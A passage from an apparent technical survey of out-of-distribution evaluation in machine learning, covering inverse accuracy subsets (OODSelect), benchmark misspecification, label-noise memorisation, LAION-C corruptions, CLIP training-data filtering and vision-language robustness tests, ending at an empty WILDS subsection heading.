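The team trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, using more than 35 architectures. For every model and every shifted image, they recorded whether the model was right. OODSelect then looks for a subset of $S$ images on which the models that did best in-distribution do worst:

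$$\min_{s}\ \text{corr}\big(a_{\text{old}},\,a_{\text{new}}(s)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j s_j=S$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is in the subset and 0 if not, $a_{\text{old}}$ lists the models' in-distribution accuracies, and $a_{\text{new}}(s)$ lists their accuracies on the chosen images, both on the probit scale. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the search gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty that keeps their sum close to $S$.

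A search that minimises a correlation will find a low one on the models it uses, so the team split the models at random, using 60% for the search, 20% to choose the search settings, and the remaining 20% to compute the final correlations. They counted a subset as inverse if its correlation was −0.3 or lower.

The table gives the largest inverse subset for each test set. The last column depends only on how the models rank, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

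| Shifted test set | Images | Correlation, all images | Largest inverse subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new institution | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (text) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS, one photo collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
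| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, one wildlife camera | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, which is true for five of the seven test sets. For the other two, hospital 5 and the PACS sketches, the rank correlation is positive, so a minority of unusual models probably accounts for the negative figure. The team accept that a subset as small as the PACS one may not be informative. On a subset of 30,000 X-ray images, both correlations are −0.99, a much stronger result than the X-ray row suggests.

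The search is also approximate and can miss subsets. At hospital 5, it reached a correlation of only −0.20 with 45,000 images but −0.66 with 50,000.

### What the selected images have in common

In the X-ray task, models trained on four collections of images had to decide whether images from a fifth showed any abnormality. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the central part of the chest) and on those with conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. One pleural category applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. The two sets also differed in the proportions of patients by sex, race and use of support devices. The share of images without any abnormality was almost the same (39% against 38%), so a change in class frequencies does not explain the result.

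These differences show which patients are over-represented in the subset, but not which cue caused the models' errors. A difference of seven points is also small enough that the selected patients look much like the rest.

For the wildlife camera, a subset of 1,000 images had a correlation of −0.77. The images the search left out, such as those of bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight, resembled the training data. The selected images included infrared pictures and partly hidden bobcats. Daylight is a plausible spurious cue, since a model that relied on it could gain accuracy on most images but lose accuracy at night.

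The team also asked AI models to describe how the selected images differed from the training images. The answers for the wildlife camera were believable and included "frost", "motion blur" and "reflections or glare". But the models also gave "extreme weather conditions" for the PACS sketches and "x-ray or radiographic" for a collection of ordinary photographs. Salaudeen and colleagues call the method inconsistent, and these answers support that.

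### Could the search find such subsets by chance?

With only two models, there is nearly always a subset of the test set that reverses their order. Suppose model A is right on 80% of images and model B on 75%, and their errors are independent. Only A is right on 20% of the images, and only B on 15%. Removing slightly more than 5% of the images, all from those that only A got right, puts B ahead on the rest.

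The main safeguard against this is the held-out models, which would not repeat the pattern if the search had merely collected lucky and unlucky answers. However, many of them were similar to models used in the search, as a ResNet-50 is to a ResNet-152. The team therefore ran a stricter version that kept each family of architectures on one side of the split. The correlations became weaker, but the conclusions held.

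Other checks support this. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation in most cases (0.86 for 5,000 X-rays). Subsets of different sizes, each found by a separate search, overlapped more than random ones would. Choosing the images that CLIP represents as least like the training images did not produce negative correlations, so the images found by the search are not just the most unusual ones.

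Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the larger subsets, but wrong labels are harder to rule out. In a task with two classes, a model gets credit on a mislabelled image only when it misclassifies the image, so better models will score worse on mislabelled images. Held-out models will show the same pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the correlation is near zero on the images that models misclassify most often. But when nearly every model fails on an image, the results vary too little to correlate with anything. Among the 2,500 to 10,000 hardest X-rays, the correlation was in fact between −0.30 and −0.44.

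Another of their results is a better argument against wrong labels as the explanation. They tested vision-language models zero-shot on the selected images, and the correlations were positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tissue slides. Simple labelling errors should have lowered the scores of the better vision-language models too. But the X-ray collections also follow different annotation guidelines. A model that learned the guidelines behind its training labels would score lower wherever the new institution's guidelines differ, while a zero-shot model never learned them. Some of the X-ray result could therefore reflect disagreement between annotators. The team warn against treating the zero-shot results as evidence of robustness, because these models may have seen both sets of images in training, or neither.

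### How many images does the model fail on?

An inverse subset can contain many more images than those on which better models do worse. In the worked example, only 100 images reverse the spurious link. The background model gets 75 fewer of those images right than the shape model, but gains an average of 0.15 correct answers per usual image. With up to 499 usual images added to the 100 reversed ones, accuracy on the combined set would still fall as in-distribution accuracy rose. The search could therefore report an inverse subset covering almost 60% of the test set, although the spurious link fails in only 10% of it.

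Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, a member of the OODSelect team, as warning that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That claim is stronger than the correlations support. On the 55,000 X-rays, the correlation of −0.46 is a moderate tendency across models and does not mean that the best model becomes the worst. Many of those X-rays may also be neutral ones that the search could include without spoiling the result.

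*Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) had already assembled a set of pictures on which the accuracy of models trained on CIFAR-10 fell as their in-distribution accuracy rose. OODSelect adds evidence of similar subsets in several benchmarks that researchers use to compare robustness methods.

### Benchmarks that reward spurious correlations

In a companion paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) examine whether the full test sets contain the shifts they are meant to test. They call a benchmark misspecified if spurious correlations do not change in ways that harm accuracy in the new domain. On such a benchmark, a model can use every correlation in its training data and still do well.

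*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, gives one form of the condition that a useful benchmark must meet: the link between the non-causal features and the label must either reverse or become sufficiently noisy in the new domain.

How much noise is sufficient depends on how useful the feature was. The point is easy to see in a one-feature version of a model that Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) use in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. The task is to predict a number $y$ from a reliable feature $x$ and a spurious feature $s$:

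$$y=x+\varepsilon,\qquad s=y+\alpha\eta$$

The noise terms $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent with variance 1, and $\alpha$ sets how noisy the spurious feature is in a given domain. Predicting $y$ from $x$ alone gives a mean squared error of 1 everywhere. If $\alpha$ is 1 in training, the best predictor is the average of $x$ and $s$, which halves the error to 0.5. In a new domain, the error of that predictor is

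$$\frac{1+\alpha^2}{4}$$

If $\alpha$ rises to 1.5, the error is 0.81, so using the spurious feature is still better than ignoring it. Using it becomes worse only when $\alpha$ exceeds $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, and at $\alpha=3$ the error is 2.5. A benchmark in which $\alpha$ rises from 1 to 1.5 therefore contains a real shift in a spurious correlation, yet the predictor that relies on that correlation scores better.

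Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features. A benchmark with a strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy therefore fails their test. They audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, and found that most fail. By this standard, all seven full test sets in the OODSelect table fail, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. The shift in Coloured MNIST reveals reliance on colour by design, because the link between colour and label reverses in the test domain.

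The conclusion may depend on how researchers divide a dataset. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the same team found spurious correlations to be a concern in CivilComments, the collection of online comments. Yet the correlation is 0.98 across all the comments in the part of CivilComments that OODSelect used.

The two papers are compatible, even though one reports that benchmarks lack harmful shifts and the other finds such shifts inside them. In the example of 1,000 images, the background model scores higher on the full set even though the shape model scores higher on the 100 reversed images. The argument also fits the near-tie in DomainBed, because a method that removes spurious features can't gain much on a test set where those features still help.

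The theorem works in only one direction, so a benchmark without a line is not necessarily a good test of spurious correlations. Teney and colleagues point out that very severe shifts produce a flat pattern, because every model does badly on the new data. A vertical pattern can also appear when models have nearly the same in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracies elsewhere. Benchmark designers therefore need evidence about the spurious feature itself. Stanford HAI describes a model for detecting a collapsed lung that picked up on chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A useful test for that model would need many images of collapsed lungs without tubes. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural events that disturb old correlations, such as a pandemic.

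### Inverse correlations within one network

Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations without selecting any images. They used the same tissue-slide dataset as the OODSelect team but varied the models differently. They took ten DenseNet networks that differed only in their random starting points and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed each group's members to respond to different features.

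Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher in-distribution accuracy usually had lower accuracy at the new hospital. Ordinary training produced a narrow range of in-distribution accuracies, and the pattern was clearer in some of the ten networks than in others. The penalised classifiers covered a wider range and showed the pattern more clearly. Their accuracy at the new hospital first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell. In theory, this happens because an extra spurious feature lowers the error in one domain and raises it in the other, as the equations above show.

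An earlier large study had reported no such trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trend disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, as in the earlier study. They also found inverse correlations in four of five other datasets. On Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the network often reached its highest in-distribution accuracy and its highest accuracy on the shifted data at different points in training.

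OODSelect's 944 models for the tissue slides nevertheless show correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 on the full test sets. Both results can be true because general skill varies so much among very different architectures that it probably explains most of the differences between them. Skill is nearly constant among versions of one network, so reliance on spurious features explains more of the difference. In-distribution accuracy can therefore help a developer choose an architecture but mislead them about how long to train it. The trade-off is not a fixed property of the task, though, as Teney and colleagues note that methods which add knowledge about the task have beaten their best results on both measures.

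### Memorised labels and irrelevant features

Label noise can also reverse the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on satellite images whose labels they had artificially linked to geographic regions, with a label-noise probability of 0.5. The correlation was negative among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. It was positive among networks trained without label noise, and weaker but still positive among those that had not fitted all the noisy labels. On Coloured MNIST, the correlation changed from positive to negative as the team added noise.

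The mechanism involves nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. To memorise a wrong label, a network has to distinguish the mislabelled image from similar ones, and it can use nuisance features to do so. Each feature may have little effect on in-distribution images, but if many of them change together in a new domain, their effects add up.

Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of features and answers according to its sign. Suppose it uses $k$ nuisance features with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, and a shift moves those features against the weights by $\gamma$ on average, with random variation $\sigma$. If $C$ is the largest score that the classifier gives to any image, and $C \le k\tau\gamma$, the probability that the shift turns a given positive answer negative is at least

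$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

With weights of 0.1, an average shift of 0.5, $\sigma=1$ and $C=10$, the bound is zero for 200 nuisance features, 71% for 250, and above 99.9% for 400.

More training data may not improve accuracy after a shift, because at a fixed rate of label noise, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the team's simulations, enlarging a noisy dataset raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift.

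Spurious correlations alone did not reverse the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy in these image experiments, but Teney and colleagues' mechanism can do so without wrong labels. The strength of the shift may explain the difference. In Sanyal and colleagues' version of Coloured MNIST, the link between colour and label is weaker in the test images, but colour can still help predict the label.

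### When the average is the right measure

If the 1,000 images are representative of those the model will see, and every error is equally serious, the background model is the better choice. Replacing it with the shape model would correct 75 answers on the reversed images but introduce 135 errors on the usual ones. On this view, a correlation that still improves overall accuracy on the new data isn't spurious in any sense that matters to the user.

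Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that a harmful correlation can be common in the real world. If a dataset reflects a historical link between occupation and gender, new data from the same society will probably reflect it too. A model that relies on the link will do well on average but keep failing on people who don't fit it. Those failures lower the average only slightly, although they may affect the same people every time.

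The average also applies only to one mix of images. If the reversed share rises from 10% to 20%, the background model's accuracy falls from 86% to 77%, below the shape model's 80%. To work out the average for any other mix, a user needs the accuracy for each group, which cannot be recovered from the average alone.

For a stable task such as sorting a large photo library, average accuracy is the figure the user needs. Accuracy by group matters more when errors fall repeatedly on the same people, when errors in one group are especially harmful, or when the mix of groups may change. The detector of collapsed lungs is an example, because the patients without a chest tube are the ones who still need a diagnosis. These groups work best if the user defines them in advance and collects enough images of each. Even with 100 images, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage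 points. An OODSelect subset is less suitable for measuring accuracy, because nobody will encounter its images separately from other images and there is no rule for deciding whether a new image belongs in it. It is useful for showing developers where to look for a failure.

Predicting performance from unlabelled images is a poor substitute for measuring it on each group. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that predict how well models will do on unlabelled shifted data. The methods failed on datasets whose groups come from a strong spurious correlation. When *ODP-Bench* instead tested five of the methods on each class of PACS separately, the average rank correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79.

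Improving accuracy for the affected group can also reduce accuracy on other images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two multimodal chat models on sets with a growing share of images containing misleading cues. Both models became more accurate on new kinds of misleading cue and less accurate on ordinary images.

Developers often don't know which training images belong to the affected group. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, identifies them by altering every training image in the same way and checking whether the trained model changes its answer. A model classifies the usual images by a shared rule but has to fit the exceptions one by one, so its answers on the exceptions change far more often. Rebalancing the Waterbirds training set on this basis raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were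 known. The method needs some exceptions in the training data, so it can't help with a reversal that first appears in the new setting.

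## LAION-C: testing models that have seen much of the web

Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training data. A pencil sketch of a dog is unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but a model trained on billions of web images has probably seen thousands of dog sketches. Researchers designed most of the tests above for ImageNet networks. A newer model may do well on them because it can handle unfamiliar images, or because its training data included similar ones.

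COCO-O tests object detectors on the classes of the COCO benchmark under six kinds of distribution shift. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a detector built on a network that learned from a very large collection of online images. Its average precision is 65.6% on COCO and 66.4% on COCO-O. The detector does no worse on the shifted images, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the network generalises well or had already learned from similar pictures.

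### ImageNet-C and familiar corruptions

For years the standard test of this kind was ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark from the Stylized-ImageNet experiments. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered ImageNet's test images with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as JPEG compression, each at five strengths. For a corruption $c$, a network's score is its total error over the five strengths divided by AlexNet's:

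$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The overall score is the average over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. On unaltered images it made only 55% as many (23.9% against 43.5%), so progress on clean images had only partly carried over to corrupted ones.

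Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the 15 corruptions but allowed other distortions. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that an allowed distortion can still resemble a test corruption. For example, overlaying slightly shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred. Networks trained on pictures with such geometric changes did much better on motion blur, even though they had not trained on it. Training with colour changes gave no such gain.

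To measure the similarity, they describe each alteration $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it makes to a network's features. The distance from a corruption to a training method is then the distance to the closest of many alterations $a$ that the method produces:

$$d=\min_{a}\ \big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

"On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness" reports training small networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple image alterations. For each combination, it measured the distance between each corruption and the most similar altered training images. The rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. The paper uses the minimum distance rather than the average because a few similar training examples are enough for a network to handle a corruption. When a network was trained on a mixture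 of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise. The paper also introduced a new set of corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, and methods designed for robustness helped much less on it.

A collection of web images can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. They also report that scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off. "Saturated" is a little strong, since average accuracy across their models stays close to 60% or above as the corruptions get stronger, which is well short of perfect. The bigger problem is that a model may score highly because it saw similar images in training,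 so a high score is no longer clear evidence that it can handle unfamiliar ones.

### Six distortions meant to be rare online

LAION-C replaces ImageNet-C's corruptions with six artificial ones. Li and colleagues chose 273 ImageNet test images for each of 16 categories, such as dog, boat and chair, and applied every corruption at five strengths, which gives about 131,000 images.

| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Mildest and strongest setting |
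|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small photographs of similar colour replace its tiles | Tiles 4 and 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Blocks slide sideways and colour channels move apart | 4 and 20 blocks |
| Vertical lines | Short strokes in the local average colour replace everything | 224 and 60 columns of strokes |
| Geometric shapes | Circles, squares and stars cover it | 150 and 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Patches of other photographs cover it | 100 and 1,200 patches |
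| Luminance checkerboard | Alternate squares of a grid become lighter or darker | Brightness changes of 50 and 150–255 |

Mosaics and stickers resemble cue-conflict images because they add pieces of other objects that can mislead a network. At the strongest setting, stickers and shapes each hide more than 90% of the object.

To show that the distortions are rare in web data, Li and colleagues compared the features a CLIP network produces for each collection of images. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which is larger when the averages and covariances of the features differ more. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. They also point out that models perform worse on LAION-C than on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C.

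This evidence is indirect. Dark photographs are hard to classify however many of them a model has trained on, so difficulty doesn't establish unfamiliarity. The distance compares whole collections, so it could be large even if LAION contained thousands of mosaics, and Mintun and colleagues' mixture experiment suggests that a small share of such images could be enough to make them familiar to a model. Photo mosaics and glitch art are both popular online, so LAION may contain examples. Searching LAION for the nearest image to each distorted picture would be a better check.

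### Models against people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on all the images, and two multimodal chat models on 48,000 of them. Nineteen students did the same task in a dark booth. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. Each student saw 600 pictures, half with one distortion and half with another, so only about six people saw each distortion. The practice session used different distortions, so nobody could learn the tested ones beforehand.

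| Accuracy (%) | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
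| Best person | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 | 47.0 |

The best model, a large vision transformer called EVA-G, beat the best people by 12 points on average and the average person by 20. The best people's score of 55.2% is the average of the best result on each distortion, so no single person achieved it. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead of models on distorted images. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and have had several successors, so their scores are a poor guide to current chat models.

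The lead comes entirely from the last three distortions in the table. On mosaics the best person still beat every model listed, and on glitched pictures the best person and EVA-02 scored almost the same. A benchmark made only of the first three distortions would have shown a tie between the best models and the best people.

The results for shapes and stickers are also somewhat doubtful. For one CLIP-trained transformer, the paper's main results list 64.4% on shapes and 24.6% on stickers, but its breakdown by distortion strength averages about 12% and 45%. Without these two distortions, EVA-02 averages 71% and the best people 64%, but that lead depends on the checkerboard distortion.

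Shapes and stickers may also be less new to the models than they seem. The EVA networks learned partly by predicting hidden parts of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that this helps when something covers the object. Mintun and colleagues' reasoning implies that such training is similar to the test even if no web image contains stickers.

Some models still answer correctly when stickers hide nearly the whole object. Li and colleagues suspect that these models use what is left of the background, in which case they may not be recognising the objects at all. Guessing from the background is sensible for these pictures, but it fails when an object appears in an unusual setting, such as a cow on a beach.

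The models' mistakes also differ from people's. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If a model is right 70% of the time and a person 55%, they should agree on 52% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, $\kappa$ is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. The measured values of $\kappa$ were no higher than about 0.45, and more accurate models did not behave more like people.

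Large models did well on several LAION-C distortions that were probably rare or absent in their training data. This is still better evidence of generalisation than a high score on ImageNet-C, but it doesn't show that the models generalise better than people do. The ranking of models also differed somewhat between the two benchmarks. Across 40 models, Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.66, which means that about 83% of pairs were in the same order on both.

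### What happens once the distortions are public

Li and colleagues checked that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify them. They fine-tuned the CLIP-trained transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, while accuracy on undistorted pictures hardly changed.

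The experiment also shows how easily LAION-C could lose its value. Anyone can recreate the distortions from the published descriptions and train a model on them, and that model would score far above people and today's best models. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on these distortions, but that isn't enough if training on similar ones helps almost as much. Developers who report a high LAION-C score should say which distortions they used in training. Testers who want a lasting measure could keep some distortions private or invent new ones for each round of tests.

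### Removing familiar images from training

A more direct approach is to control the training set. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP without the web images that most resembled the test images. They began with 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added ImageNet's training set.

They measured the similarity $s$ of two images by comparing the codes that another CLIP network gave them. For each test image $t$, they found its closest match in ImageNet's training set and removed every web image $x$ that was closer still:

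$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z)$$

The web images that remained were no more similar to the test than ImageNet's own photographs.

Researchers had good reason to suspect that similarity between test and training images mattered. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, had near-duplicates in LAION, while only 0.04% had them in ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those without a similar counterpart.

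Yet removing 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone that had the same accuracy on ordinary test images would be expected to get about 14%. On ImageNet-R, which contains art, cartoons and other depictions, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

However, the filter removed only sketches that closely resembled one in the test, and kept many others. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to remove the whole domain. They labelled 19,000 LAION images as photographs, renditions (pictures with flat or simplified textures, such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and used them to sort the full collection, accepting an image only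 at a confidence level where 98% of such decisions had been correct. This gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the images before the earlier filter was applied, and at least 6.4% of those it kept.

They then trained the same small version of CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed pictures of the wrong domain.

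| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. Adding back only the renditions restored the accuracy completely (last row), so the loss was not due to the ambiguous images that the filter had also discarded. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. This is the main reason to expect a similar loss in larger models, although nobody has repeated the experiment with billions of images.

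The model trained only on photographs did generalise a little. Its 17.8% accuracy is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes, though some of it may come from renditions left in the training data by mistake, since a 2% error rate would leave about a million wrongly sorted images. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. On unusual photographs, including ObjectNet's, the photograph-only model's effective robustness matched that of models trained on unfiltered web images.

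The two experiments are compatible. CLIP does much better on a test picture if it has seen other pictures in that style, but it does not need to have seen the picture itself or anything very close to it. Fang and colleagues had traced CLIP's robustness to its training distribution, and these results show that part of the benefit came from pictures in the same style as the test images. For drawings, much of what looked like domain generalisation was ordinary generalisation to new images within a familiar domain.

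### A harder test for CLIP

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* that standard domain generalisation benchmarks are also too easy for CLIP. They scored how unfamiliar each domain is relative to the others and found that domains from the same benchmark cluster together. Leaving one domain out therefore tests a model on data close to what it has just trained on.

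Their alternative is to fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet and test it on 33 varied datasets, each scored by its distance from ImageNet. The score averages two measures, one for unfamiliar images and one for unfamiliar class names. Fine-tuning helped less on datasets with higher scores (a correlation of −0.76), and on the most distant datasets every method that retrained the whole network did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning.

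On its own, the image measure barely correlated with the results (−0.10), while the class-name measure had a correlation of −0.61. The test may therefore measure how well models handle new classes more than how well they handle new styles of picture. The scores measure distance from ImageNet, so CLIP's original training data could still include examples similar to those in a high-scoring dataset.

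To deal with that, Son and colleagues tried to make CLIP forget the six styles in DomainNet, one of the DomainBed datasets. They trained it to treat DomainNet's images as indistinguishable from random noise, while continuing to train it on 595,000 captioned pictures to preserve its general ability. Accuracy on quick drawings fell from 12.1% to 0.3%, but accuracy on clip art fell only from 64.3% to 53.0%. The method takes little compute and produces an approximation of a model that has never seen these styles, but the model had clearly not forgotten clip art.

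Fine-tuning this model on ImageNet and the captioned pictures gave an average of 49.0% on the 33 datasets. Son and colleagues' method, which trains a separate output to describe the style so that the classifier can ignore it, reached 52.1%.

### Which everyday changes hurt vision-language models

Vision-language models, which connect images with text, now do many jobs besides naming objects. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) asked 11 such models, all with openly available parameters, questions about images altered in 49 ways. Most alterations had three strengths, making 133 conditions in total. The main results cover nine of the models, which averaged about 88% on the unaltered images of MMBench, a test that depends heavily on seeing the picture.

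Most mild changes caused drops of a point or less. Strong upsampling (enlarging the picture artificially) and elastic distortion caused the largest drops, of up to 34 points.

| Change to the image | Average drop on MMBench |
|---|---|
| Turned upside down | 10.3 points |
| Colours inverted | 10.1 points |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 points |
| Mirrored left to right | 6.9 points |
| Colour removed | 3.2 points |
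| Strongly darkened | 1.6 points |

Models can answer some questions without the picture, so Saxena and colleagues also divide each drop by what the picture contributes:

$$\text{relative error}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{no image}}}$$

On MMBench, the image adds about 47 points, and turning it upside down removes 22% of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, a set of specialist questions, the image adds only 12 points. Turning it upside down causes a smaller drop there, 4.2 points, but this is about 35% of the gain.

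Some of these drops may not reflect real errors. Mirroring moves an object from the left to the right, and inverting the colours turns a white car black. Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers, so a model that described the altered picture correctly could be marked wrong. This doesn't apply to blur. Glass blur did more harm at its mildest setting than at stronger ones, which the team takes as evidence that visible damage is a poor guide to difficulty. It could also mean that the settings don't rank the blur correctly by strength.

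They suggest that moving or resampling small regions disrupts the patches into which transformers divide an image, whereas noise and compression leave the layout intact. The models may also be more familiar with compressed pictures, which are much more common online than upside-down ones. The models had at most about 30 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may be less fragile.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 vision-language models on images with natural-looking but misleading content. Some showed objects with the wrong name attached, and others came from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The most harmful images were generated pictures of ten kinds of animal. A search program had rewritten the image generator's prompts until most of the pictures fooled a classifier, producing scenes such as green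 dogs in clothes stretching in fog. CLIP classified 38% of the generated pictures correctly.

SigLIP 2 did best overall. Versions of CLIP trained to resist small deliberate alterations did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A and on photographs with misleading labels, so training against one kind of change again did not protect against another. Because the team selected or optimised the images to cause errors, the scores show that these weaknesses exist but not how often they would matter in use.

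### When the training data are secret

Mayilvahanan and colleagues could filter LAION because it is public, but the developers of most leading models don't release their training data. Even so, if a model gets a low score on upside-down pictures that people find easy, the failure is real whether or not similar pictures were in its training set. A high score shows that the model can handle that kind of picture, which may be all a user needs, but it doesn't show that the model would handle a kind it has never seen.

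Testers can rule out some explanations without seeing the training data. Photographs taken after training ended can't have been in the training set, although it may have included others in the same style. A newly invented distortion is less likely to have appeared there, even in a similar form. Suppose a model gets 90% on a published distortion and 60% on a new one that people find equally hard. Exposure to the published distortion could plausibly explain the difference, though the new one may also be harder for machines. If the model gets 90% on both, exposure to the published distortion probably doesn't explain its score.

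Researchers can also study open models in place of closed ones. The filtering experiments suggest that a closed model which does well on sketches has trained on many of them, but this extrapolates to a much larger model with a different training method. Only the developer can check it, by searching the training set for images from the domain being tested or by training a smaller version of the model without them.

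## Hospitals and wildlife cameras: moving a classifier to a new site

A hospital that buys a classifier needs to know how well it will work on the hospital's own scans, and a score on mosaics or upside-down pictures does little to show that. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets whose domains are real ones, such as hospitals, cameras and countries. Two of these datasets are Camelyon17, which has tissue slides from five hospitals, and iWildCam, which has wildlife photographs from 323 motion-activated cameras.

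### Scores at known and new sites

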